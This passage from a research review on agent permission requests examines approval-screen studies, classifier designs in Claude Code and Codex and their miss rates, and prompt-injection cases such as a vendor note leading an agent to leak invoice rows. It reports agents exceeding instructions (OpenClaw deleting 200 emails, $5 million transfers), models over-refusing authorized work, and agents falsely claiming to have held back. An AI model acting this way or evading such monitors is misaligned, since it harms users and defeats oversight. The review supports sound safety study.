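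About three quarters of the practitioners also said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If these reports are accurate, *m* should be lower for a deletion than for a routine command. Yan's participants showed no such pattern. Among those who decided on every action, 12 of 34 approved the permanent deletion, and the same number approved the insurance, the bank transactions and the private messages. Yan's participants had less technical experience than the practitioners, and the timesheet was not really theirs.

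If repetition wears down attention, an agent that asks less often should get better answers. A direct test would vary only the number of permission requests and measure how much overreach users approve. No such experiment seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest study, *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), varied when users check an agent's work. In a preliminary study, seven of eight participants disliked checking only at the end, because one early error could spoil all the later steps, but checking every step took too much effort. The researchers therefore calculated the checkpoints that minimize the expected total time, including the time to find an error, correct it and redo the later steps.

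In the main experiment, 48 people used both these intermediate checkpoints and a single check at the end. The checkpoints reduced average completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. But Zhou and colleagues measured how efficiently people repair an agent's mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button. They did not test whether people notice that an agent is doing something they never allowed. Their model also assumes that the work can be redone, which isn't true of an email that has already been sent.

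Two of Yan's groups can be roughly compared, since both saw all seven unrequested actions but one answered 18 prompts and the other only 10. The group with fewer prompts approved slightly more overreach (46.1% against 40.3%), a difference small enough to be due to chance. The sessions were too short to show the effect of months of prompts. Model review may also have influenced the answers in other ways, for example by leading people to assume that a system had already removed the worst actions.

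### What the request should show

Even an attentive user can approve the wrong action if the permission request leaves out what matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A prompt injection in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks whether it may send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

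To test what helps, Hossain and colleagues showed 80 volunteers one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of which violated the user's stated restrictions. The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added the exact details of the tool call. The third also showed the original restriction and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organized them around the result of the action. The last column of the table is the ratio of the two approval rates, the factor by which a yes cuts the odds of a violation.

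| Screen | Violations approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Value of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.7 |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 2.1 |
| Restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 2.7 |
| Same facts, organized by result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The fourth screen's better organization may also have helped, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer violations with that screen than with the full log, with a range of uncertainty from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

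The fuller screens also have drawbacks. Users took about twice as long with the fourth screen as with the short description, and they turned down more harmless requests. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the action. If the ink agent's user makes mistakes at the rates in the table, and the costs are the same as before, the fourth screen leads to a smaller average loss than the short description when the chance of an objection is above about 1.4%. Below that, the extra reading and additional mistaken refusals outweigh the mistakes it prevents.

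The fourth screen combines several elements that an agent could use in its own requests. It shows the user's restriction word for word, so nobody has to remember it. It then shows the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from a record of the agent's actions rather than the agent's own description. Directly above the buttons, one statement gives the combined effect of the earlier steps and the proposed one: the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would be sent to the auditor. The user can open the log entries behind this statement, and the screen marks any missing evidence. It leaves the user to judge whether the action breaks the restriction.

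For the June subscription, such a request might read: "In January you asked me to reorder printer ink whenever it runs low. Since then I have bought single cartridges at €38 each. The only ink on sale now comes by subscription, from a seller you have not used before. The seller would charge your card €20 every month until you cancel. Shall I subscribe?" If the agent asked only "Shall I reorder the ink?", almost everyone would probably say yes, including people who don't want a subscription.

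A summary like this is useful only if it is correct. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces which files went into which others. In a separate test with 120 violations, it identified 107, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. When parts of the record were missing, it found only 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. Users may trust a confident summary that omits the important step, but the experiment didn't test this because it included no wrong summaries. Hossain and colleagues cite an interface that helped people find errors in an agent's work faster but made them more confident when they were wrong.

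When a violation depended on a chain of several files, people approved 7 of 30 requests with the fourth screen and 7 of 30 with the full log. The summary may have been too compressed, and a short list of the steps might have been clearer. Violations were also far more common in the experiment than in ordinary use. When nearly every request is harmless, people may approve requests out of habit even on a well-designed screen, as Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 for consent dialogs that resembled familiar boilerplate.

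### Asking again when the details change

A well-informed yes still applies only to what the user saw. If the seller raises the monthly charge from €20 to €25 between the approval and the checkout, the user has not agreed to the new price. European payment law deals with this by tying the authentication code for an online payment to one amount and one payee, so a shop can't use a code for €20 to collect €25.

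An agent's task usually has more parts than a payment, and making the user approve everything again after each change would waste their attention. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for finding which approvals a change affects. The system keeps a graph with three kinds of entries: what the user has authorized, facts from reliable sources such as a current fare, and values derived from these, such as the total payment. Links record which entries depend on which. When an entry changes, the system invalidates everything that depends on it and leaves the rest alone.

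Suppose a user has approved flights for two passengers at up to $100 each, then changes the second passenger's travel date. The flight chosen for that passenger is no longer valid, so the agent looks up a new one. If it costs $80, the agent can book it under the existing limit. If it costs $120, the agent has to show the user the new flight, say that it is $20 over the limit, and ask whether to raise the limit for this passenger. It doesn't ask about the first passenger again.

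When several things are missing, the system requests only those it cannot work out from the others. If it lacks the total because it lacks the current fare, it looks up the fare and calculates the total. It checks everything again immediately before acting, in case something has changed since the approval. The user cannot override some business rules, such as a ban on refunding certain tickets, so the system blocks any action that would break them without asking the user.

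Wang and colleagues also require separate approval for consequences that a user could easily overlook. For example, a user who agrees to put a nonrefundable $500 certificate towards a $348 fare may not notice that the remaining $152 will be lost. When the researchers removed this extra approval in tests on 50 airline tasks, the number of tasks with at least one unsafe change rose for all three models, from 0 to 2, from 4 to 9 and from 2 to 7.

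Each of the three models was tested on 164 airline and retail tasks. The number of runs with an unsafe change fell from 75 of 492 without the system to 8 with it. Another test used constructed cases in which permissions or facts changed repeatedly and the user would answer at most four requests. An agent that kept using its old approvals reached a safe and correct result in 25.0% of these cases, because it often acted on outdated permission. An agent that discarded every approval and started again also reached 25.0%, because it usually ran out of answers before it could finish. The selective method reached 91.7%.

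Other programs played the users, so these results don't show whether real people would read the second request more carefully than the first. The method also requires a developer to specify what depends on what for every tool. If nobody records that the return policy depends on the seller, the user's approval of the old policy will remain in place when the seller changes.

Some changes don't affect anything the user cares about, and it would be tiresome to be asked about a price difference of one cent. An agent can avoid such needless questions by asking the user to approve a limit at the start: "Shall I subscribe, as long as it costs no more than €22 a month?" It can then proceed if the price falls or rises slightly within the limit, but must ask again if the charge is €25. ConLeash, another proposed permission system, similarly reuses an approval only within stated boundaries.

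### Questions that a yes can answer

The agent also has to interpret the answer. In DelegationBench, Pochampally continued 227 runs in which an agent had stopped to ask the user a question, and always replied, "Yes, go ahead with that action." This fully answered the 120 questions that only asked for permission, and the agent then used the relevant tool in 97.5% of those cases. It did so in 75.0% of cases when it had asked for both permission and information, 65.0% when it had offered an alternative, and 33.3% when it had asked about timing.

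When the agent did nothing after the user said yes, the cause was mostly the wording of its question. If an agent asks "Shall I subscribe now or wait until Monday?" and the user replies "yes", the user has not chosen either option. It is sensible for the agent to hesitate then, although the user may believe the matter is settled.

An agent that goes ahead after an incomplete answer may cause more trouble. In three quarters of the mixed cases, the agent used the tool even though the reply contained none of the information it had asked for. It must have found the missing detail elsewhere or chosen one itself. Two reviewers checked 40 of the tool calls made after an approval and judged that all of them carried out the intended action, so the agents may usually have chosen well. But the scenarios were simple, and the user had no chance to see the detail before approving it.

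An agent can avoid this problem by getting missing facts, such as the page count, before it asks for permission. If the user still has a choice to make, the buttons should name the options, such as "Subscribe for €20 a month" and "Don't subscribe", so that a click can have only one meaning.

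## When asking is the wrong response

A permission question works only if the person answering it can settle the matter. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026) lists what people need to oversee an AI system: the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. A user who lacks one of these may read the question carefully and still give an answer of little use.

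### Permissions that the user cannot give

Suppose an employee asks an agent to find an invoice in the mailbox of Maria, a colleague on holiday, and the agent has the technical access to open it. The employee would immediately say yes if the agent asked for permission, but cannot consent on Maria's behalf, so asking would only waste time. The agent should decline and name someone who can decide, such as Maria or an administrator.

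If the action is unlawful, nobody can permit it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has a class of "root" rules that neither users nor developers can override. In one example, a developer has told a library assistant to output any book in full, but the assistant declines where this would infringe the author's rights and offers a summary instead.

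Often the agent can't tell who has the right to decide. The employee may be Maria's deputy, with access for this purpose. The agent should check the company's access records rather than ask the employee, who wants the invoice and so has a reason to say yes.

### After the user has said no

Suppose the user turned down the ink subscription on Monday and the printer is still empty on Tuesday. The user may have misread the first question, so a second one seems harmless. But in the earlier example, a no raised the chance of an objection from 2% to about 20%. At 20%, asking again costs about €17 on average, mostly through mistaken approvals, while leaving the printer empty costs about €8. The agent should therefore accept the no, even though it is probably a mistake. (This assumes that the second answer is no more reliable than the first.)

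The agent can say that it has not subscribed and leave it to the user to reopen the matter. It can reasonably ask again if the offer changes in a way that might change the user's answer, for example if the seller starts to sell single cartridges, but a 50-cent discount is not enough.

### Questions that an attacker has shaped

In another of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for an email summarizing it. The article's last line is an instruction to search the user's mailbox for "SSN" (social security numbers) and forward the results to an outside address. OpenAI wants the model to draft the summary, point out the extra line, ask whether the user wants that instruction followed, and send nothing in the meantime. Asking is useful here because the line was part of the user's own message and the model discloses where it found the instruction.

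A question is much less useful if the attacker has influenced its wording. If a hidden line on the ink seller's page says the user already has a delivery plan, and the agent believes it, the agent may ask, "Shall I confirm your delivery plan?" The user, who has been getting ink since January, will probably say yes. Under OpenAI's rules, such text has no authority unless a user or developer grants it, so the agent has nothing to ask the user about. It should ignore the line, continue with the original task, and report what it found.

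OpenAI also describes a harder case, in which a user tells the agent to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has altered the page to tell readers to switch off two-factor authentication. OpenAI wants the agent to explain its suspicion and ask the user to confirm. The explanation should make the user less likely to approve the change by mistake, but a user who trusts the wiki may not know what the IT department originally wrote. Contacting the department would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the page.

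### When nobody is there to answer

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. In the paper's tests, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which could leave a traveller with no flight. Suppose the user is asleep and the next departure has only aisle seats left.

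If the agent stops, the user keeps the original flight but loses the benefit of the change, such as being able to attend a meeting. The loss is greater if the agent doesn't tell the user it has stopped. Liu and colleagues gave agents tasks that the agents should not have carried out, and 17.8% of runs ended with neither the harmful action nor a clear refusal or question. A user who finds no message in the morning may assume that the agent has changed the flight.

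Waiting for an answer keeps the choice open, but the aisle seats may sell out overnight. Waiting is worthwhile only if the delay costs less than asking saves on average compared with proceeding, which was €1.90 in the earlier ink example with a 2% chance of an objection. The agent also has to check prices and seats again when the user wakes up. OpenAI requires a time limit on any task that a model carries out on its own, after which the model must stop until the user confirms new limits.

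The agent could instead do only the reversible part, such as placing a free hold on an aisle seat while leaving the old booking alone. The user then has to finish or undo the work, and the hold may expire first. The order of steps matters because a half-finished task can be worse than one never started. If the agent cancels the old flight last, an interruption before then still leaves the user with a ticket. OpenAI recommends making backups and trial runs before irreversible steps. In its example, a user asks for old promotional emails to be deleted, and the assistant suggests archiving them so that the user can recover any that matter.

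Sometimes the agent can get the same result in a safer way. If the airline lets passengers switch flights in one step, the agent can request a switch that goes through only if a window seat is free. The user then either gets what they asked for or keeps the old flight. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing agents in risky situations, defines one set of actions that would fulfil the request and another that would avoid the risk. If the two sets overlap, the agent should choose an action from the overlap and not refuse merely because there is a risk. The safer option may cost a change fee, and the user must have permitted it. If the user has said no, another way to reach the same goal may be what they meant to rule out.

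The agent could have avoided much of this by looking up the seats while the user was still awake. At ten in the evening, the user could easily have answered the question "If there is no window seat, shall I take an aisle seat?"

### Limits that no estimate can change

When the possible loss is very large, the cut-offs become so low that no agent can apply them reliably. Suppose an agent could save a company's finance staff €100 worth of work by transferring the company's entire reserves of €10 million to a new account. If the agent can't ask, it should refuse whenever the chance that the transfer is unwanted exceeds about 1 in 100,000. If it can ask someone who approves four in ten unwanted transfers, the upper cut-off is still only about 1 in 40,000.

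Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 transfers without an objection. An agent that guesses the rate is one in a million when it is one in a thousand accepts an expected loss of €10,000 to save €100. This strongly supports prohibiting such transfers outright, whatever the agent's estimate. In Liu and colleagues' tests, three models tried to send $5 million in a task where they should have held back. The transfers failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

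A fixed limit is also harder to argue away. An attacker can give reasons why this transfer is safe, and each reason may lower the agent's estimate of the risk. OpenAI tells its models not to let users' messages or web pages influence how they interpret higher-ranking rules, even if the text claims that thousands of people will otherwise die.

However, a fixed limit still depends on an estimate, which the person who writes it makes once for a whole class of actions instead of leaving the agent to make one for each case. If one transfer in 10,000 is unwanted, blocking all 10,000 wastes about €1 million of work and prevents a €10 million loss. If only one in a million is unwanted, preventing the same loss wastes €100 million of work. A rule may also cover cases that its author never considered. For example, a ban on deleting customer records would stop a company from erasing a customer's data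 even when the customer has a legal right to have it erased.

Fixed limits make the most sense when a mistake would be ruinous, legitimate uses are rare, and a person can still do them without the agent. Moving all of a company's reserves meets these conditions, but deleting files in general does not. The limit should depend on a fact that a program can check, such as the amount or the recipient, because a model's assessment of danger is often wrong.

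Nobody can override OpenAI's root rules, and if two of them conflict, the model should do nothing. OpenAI also prohibits high-risk activities, including hacking, deception, acquiring resources and starting further agents, unless the model's instructions explicitly authorize them. This exception presumably lets a security firm direct an agent to attack the firm's own test systems.

### Permitted work that looks dangerous

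Models already refuse or abandon a lot of legitimate work. In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 groups of four tasks. The tasks in each group share a topic and a set of tools, and their workflows are similar. One is ordinary, one looks risky but is authorized, one looks routine but involves something unauthorized, and one is openly harmful. The agent learns some of the relevant facts only as it works. The table gives results for six of the 17 models and agent products tested.

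| Model | Risky-looking authorized tasks completed | Routine-looking unauthorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

The 71.3% of authorized tasks that GPT-5.5 did not complete include both refusals and tasks it attempted but got wrong. But results from the two Qwen models suggest that caution is a large part of the problem. The uncensored version completed 90.2% of these tasks, so the ordinary version was probably capable of most of them too.

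The uncensored version also let through about a third of the unauthorized actions. If an unauthorized action is twenty times as bad as an authorized task left undone, this version does less damage overall only when fewer than about 8% of tasks are unauthorized. If it is a thousand times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.17%. Excessive refusal may therefore be acceptable in an agent that handles dangerous work but not in one that mostly tidies folders.

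Developers may be able to make agents complete more authorized tasks without allowing more unauthorized actions. Yang and colleagues trained a small model to correct an agent's reasoning just before each action. Across ten models and products, this raised completion of authorized tasks that looked risky by an average of 18.2 percentage points and blocking of unauthorized actions by 5.4 points. GPT-5.5's completion rate rose from 28.7% to 57.8%, and it still blocked 99.5% of unauthorized actions, although its safety score across all four kinds of task fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. Adding GuardAgent, an existing safeguard that only checks tool calls, lowered GPT-5.5's completion rate to 18.2%. The correcting model was trained on tasks built in the same way as the test tasks, so it may help less on other tasks. Language models also simulated the tools and scored the runs.

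### Risks that the evidence has already resolved

*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tests the last decision before an action takes effect. The model reads a request, a proposed action and the available evidence, and either proceeds or holds. Asking the user counts as holding, so a wrong hold may result only in a needless question. Of the 106 scenarios, 56 call for proceeding and 50 for holding. Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the models wrongly held 28.1% of the permitted actions and wrongly allowed 1.0% of the unsafe ones.

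Many scenarios draw on real scandals. In one, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 benefit recipients, although a legal review has found the calculation method unlawful. All 30 combinations held. In its counterpart, the agent has a single notice to send, and signed checks confirm that the notice is lawful, the recipient's records meet the legal test and due process has been followed. Of the 30 combinations, 24 still held. Models may recognize the scandal and overlook the evidence that makes this case different.

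The exact rate of wrong holds is uncertain. In 17 scenarios, the test software added a risk warning because it matched words such as "score" in the names of audit tools, and excluding those scenarios lowers the rate to 19.4%. Using the majority label of three independent raters raises it to 41.1%. The prompt also told models to ask about actions that are external, sensitive or costly. A debt notice is arguably all three, so some of the models that held may have been following instructions.

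More reasoning does not reliably reduce how often models wrongly hold permitted actions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite held 14.3% of them with minimal reasoning and 30.4% with high reasoning, while GPT-5.4 nano's rate fell from 80.4% without reasoning to 44.6% with it.

### Agents that fail to stop

AgentAbstain suggests the opposite. Liu and colleagues wrote 263 pairs of tasks in which one version is fine to carry out and the other contains a single obstacle, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or two documents that contradict each other. On average, the 17 models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks without an obstacle but only 59.1% of those with one. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. An agent that always acted or always refused would have scored zero on this measure.

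Liu and colleagues also count silent stops as failures, so agents didn't necessarily do harm in the remaining 41% of cases. In about 22% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent delivered something it should have withheld. These include the 2.6% in which it acted and then claimed to have held back. Such a false claim is the worst outcome for an unattended run, since the agent's message may be all the user sees in the morning.

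The three studies are compatible if models react more to how dangerous a task looks than to whether it is permitted or possible. The authorized tasks in AgentBoundary and SteerBench-Work look alarming, while many obstacles in AgentAbstain look mundane. In AgentAbstain, models did worst when sources contradicted each other, getting both versions of the task right in only 28% of pairs. Where the obstacle appeared only during the task, in 74% of failures the agent carried on after a tool had already shown it the obstacle. If this explanation is right, making models more cautious in general would increase needless refusals without reliably making them stop when two files contradict each other.

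### OpenAI's written principles

OpenAI's rules for its models try to prevent both errors. Before a long task, the user and the model should agree on what the model may do, what it may spend, and when it must pause for approval. The model must not exceed these limits, even if that seems to be in the user's interest, but it can ask the user to extend them. In OpenAI's example of booking a business trip to London, the model proposes a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to complete the bookings, and asks the user to approve the whole plan at once. OpenAI warns that frequent confirmations of trivial actions could train users to approve everything.

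Within the agreed limits, the model should ask before a potentially damaging action if an instruction doesn't fit what the user seems to want, the user may have made a mistake, or the source of the instruction is unclear. Otherwise it should assume the user wants what an average, reasonable person would want. It should refuse only if a higher-ranking rule requires it.

These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026. *Model Release Notes* (OpenAI, 2026) lists changes on other matters, such as conversations with teenagers and false premises, and some unspecified small edits. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document. GPT-5.5's low completion rate on authorized tasks that look risky is consistent with this, at least where the model refused them.

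## How deployed agents sort actions

Written principles, such as OpenAI's, influence what a model tries to do but can't stop it from doing something else. The same is true of instructions typed into a conversation, as Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, discovered in February 2026.

### An instruction that nothing enforced

Yue was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage a mailbox. She asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). The agent had performed well for weeks on a test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 emails from her real one without asking.

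Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which Yue orders the agent to stop. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her post on X: "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She had to run to her computer instead.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake" to assume that what worked on a small inbox would work on a large one. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* places the failure during compaction, when an agent shortens the earlier conversation to make room for new material. The shortened version probably left out the instruction to wait. The test inbox was likely too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of successful use there would not have exposed this risk.

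Yan cites the incident to show that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily enforced. If the program connecting the agent to the mailbox had held every deletion until Yue clicked a button, it would not have mattered whether the model still had her instruction. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent afterwards apologized and promised it would not happen again, but that promise was also only text in the conversation and could disappear in the same way.

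Claude Code users can set limits in the conversation or through a deny rule. If a user says "don't push" in auto mode, a second model blocks attempts to send code to another repository, even where the default rules would allow them. That model finds the limit by rereading the conversation at each check, and Anthropic warns that compaction, which shortens the conversation, can remove the message that set it. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the program stores outside the conversation and applies in every mode.

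### How Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before most commands and file changes, and users accept 93% of these requests. Anthropic built auto mode to replace most of them. It divides actions into three groups:

- Some pass by rule. Reading a file or searching text changes nothing, and users can add rules for particular commands, such as running a code formatter.
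- Edits to files inside the project pass without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.
- A classifier, which is a separate language model, judges most of what remains, including system commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

In the first two groups, a mistake does little harm or is easy to undo, so asking first usually isn't worth the interruption. Auto mode suspends some broad rules that users have saved, such as permission to run any Python script, because those rules would let the most damaging commands bypass the classifier.

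The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive justification can't affect the decision, and removes the results of tool calls because they may contain an attacker's text. Without those results, if the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

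Under the classifier's instructions, anything the agent chose by itself is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" therefore doesn't authorize the agent to delete a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, so it doesn't authorize a fix.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a yes or no without reasoning and has instructions to block when in doubt. Actions it clears run immediately. The second stage reviews the actions the first one flags, using the same information but reasoning before it decides. Anthropic tested both stages on real tool calls by its employees, real cases of overreach, and synthetic attempts to leak data.

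| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overreach missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

### What the error rates imply about costs

The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged, so it reduces wrong blocks but increases misses. In these tests, it released about 95% of the harmless calls that the first stage had flagged and about 11% of the overreach.

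Whether this is a good trade depends on how common overreach is and how much each error costs. Let *q* be the share of reviewed actions that are overreach, *W* the cost of a wrong block and *L* the loss from a missed case. For each reviewed action, the second stage saves 0.081(1 − *q*)*W* on average by avoiding wrong blocks and loses 0.104*qL* through extra misses. Leaving aside the cost of running it, the second stage is worthwhile when

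*L* / *W* < 0.78 × (1 − *q*) / *q*.

If one reviewed action in 1,000 is overreach, the second stage does more good than harm as long as a missed case is less than about 780 times as bad as a wrong block. At one in 100, the limit is 77, and at one in 10,000 it is about 7,800. Anthropic gives no figure for this rate, *q*, so we can't infer from its choice of two stages exactly how much worse it considers a missed case than a wrong block. The choice makes sense if overreach is rare or usually easy to repair.

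When auto mode wrongly blocks an action, the agent generally only has to retry. If a retry costs 10 cents and one action in 1,000 is overreach, the second stage pays off only if the average missed case costs less than about €78, and overwriting colleagues' code could easily cost more than that.

But wrong blocks do more harm as they accumulate, because auto mode goes back to asking the user after 20 blocks in a session. With the first stage alone, wrong blocks would reach that limit after about 235 calls like those in the test, compared with about 5,000 with both stages. Frequent interruptions may also lead users to turn off the checks completely, which would let every case of overreach through. Anthropic compares auto mode mainly with running without checks.

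The 0.4% figure, or 40 blocks in 10,000 calls from ordinary work, may slightly overstate the rate of wrong blocks. If ten of those calls were overreach, about eight of the 40 blocks would have been correct.

### How much 52 cases can show

The 17% corresponds to nine misses in 52 cases. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of misses, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It may be an average over repeated runs.

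The second stage can only add misses, so the direction of the change is certain, but its size depends on five or six cases. The limit of 780 for the cost ratio could therefore be as low as 350 or as high as 1,900.

These ranges also depend on the 52 cases being representative of overreach in general. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee rejected the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, so the classifier may do worse on new ones.

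Yan's participants approved a larger share of unrequested actions than the classifier did, but some of those actions were harmless, while Anthropic's cases were dangerous commands. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the classifier is more reliable than a person. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for users who review every action carefully, and advises against replacing human review of high-stakes systems with it.

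### Consent that covers less than the action

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes). The agent took this as a reason to force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared repository, and the classifier treated the request as consent. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent.

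The January instruction about printer ink is the same kind of consent, and a classifier that checked only for any sign of approval might allow the subscription. In DelegationBench, by contrast, models took almost no actions that the user hadn't requested. They may be better at detecting whether a request exists than at judging what it covers.

Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt. Under its current documentation, a user's approval in conversation counts only if it names both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch a force push would overwrite. "You can force-push" is not enough. Unless the user says otherwise, the approval covers one action. The documentation gives no new error rates, so it is unclear how reliably the classifier applies this standard.

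Agents sometimes read too much into an instruction. In one incident Anthropic logged, an agent asked to "clean up old branches" issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies. Another agent, told to "cancel my job", chose the job with the most similar name. Anthropic designed auto mode to block both actions.

### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task, without trying to get around the block. A wrong block then does less harm, so blocking is justified at a lower probability of an objection. In the ink example, missing a wanted subscription costs €10, so an agent that can't ask should refuse when the probability of an objection is above 4.8%. If the agent could usually find another acceptable seller, so that a refusal cost only €1,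 the cut-off would fall to 0.5%.

After three consecutive blocks or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user about further actions. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the action. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, such as which servers belong to the company. Users can also open a list of recent blocks and approve a retry, or write rules that always require a prompt for certain commands.

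Auto mode therefore usually blocks a single doubtful action instead of asking the user about it. Under the two cut-offs, the agent would ask if the user's answer was informative enough. Auto mode gives up those answers to avoid interruptions. This is sensible when the user is away or approves nearly everything, but less so when an attentive user could settle the matter in a few seconds.

Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions, unless the user's request depends on them. This may save time when the missing detail is unimportant. But in Ji and colleagues' tests, agents that acted on an ambiguous description chose a wrong target three times out of four. The classifier would then have to catch the wrong guess without seeing the search results the agent based it on.

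Deletions of vital folders, such as the user's home directory, are an exception. In a terminal, Claude Code normally asks the user first. If nobody answers within two minutes, it denies the deletion and tells the agent how to continue. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further deletions of this kind without asking, until the user sends a new message.

The current documentation differs from the original description in several other ways:

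- Auto mode is now the default for new interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor. Many people will therefore rely on the classifier without having chosen to.
- The default classifier is Claude Sonnet 5, whereas the published error rates come from Sonnet 4.6.
- Anthropic originally listed pushing directly to a project's main branch among the actions to block. The agent may now do so, although the classifier still checks what it sends.
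- Before a command that would discard unsaved changes to the project's history, Claude Code checks whether such changes exist and tells the classifier. This replaces a guess with a fact.
- An unattended run used to end when it reached the limit on blocks. It now continues without the blocked actions. This avoids losing hours of work, but it also removes a point at which someone would probably have looked at what was going wrong.

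### How Codex uses a sandbox

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, relies first on a sandbox, in which the operating system limits which files commands can change and whether they can reach the internet. Under the standard setting described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex edits files and runs commands in the project folder without asking, but asks before it changes files elsewhere or uses the network.

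OpenAI recommends this setting for folders under version control, because the user can undo mistakes there, and a read-only setting for other folders. The sandbox also makes the version history folder read-only, which protects the record needed to undo changes.

Users can change when Codex asks for permission, and OpenAI lists three common policies. Under "untrusted", Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Under "on-request", it asks when it needs to leave the sandbox. Under "never", it doesn't ask, but the sandbox still limits it unless the user removes the sandbox too.

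An optional feature called Auto-review has a second agent, instead of the user, review most requests to leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without Auto-review, Codex would have interrupted users for all 720 actions.

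The reviewer can approve a high-risk action if the user has clearly authorized it, but it denies critical-risk actions even with authorization. A fixed limit like this suits actions that could cause ruinous losses. If the review itself fails, the action does not run.

In OpenAI's tests, Codex's reviewer missed 9.7% of overreach. Claude Code's classifier missed 17% in Anthropic's tests, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones. Codex's reviewer also approved 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI's employees had approved. People approve some actions by mistake, so the reviewer may have been right in a few of the cases where it disagreed.

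The two reviewers also receive different evidence. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer typically gets the results of relevant tool calls and can make its own read-only checks. It could therefore confirm where job abc123 came from, but it also has to read text that an attacker may have written. When Anthropic let its classifier see tool results and the agent's messages, the classifier did worse on the overreach cases. Anthropic suspects that a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's account more influence. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security and never examines what the agent does inside the sandbox.

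### Commercial agents compared

Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (which works with files on the user's computer), ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode (which operates a remote browser) and Codex. They used new accounts and tried each permission setting, giving the agents tasks that the setting should allow or prevent. They then withdrew the permission to see whether access ended.

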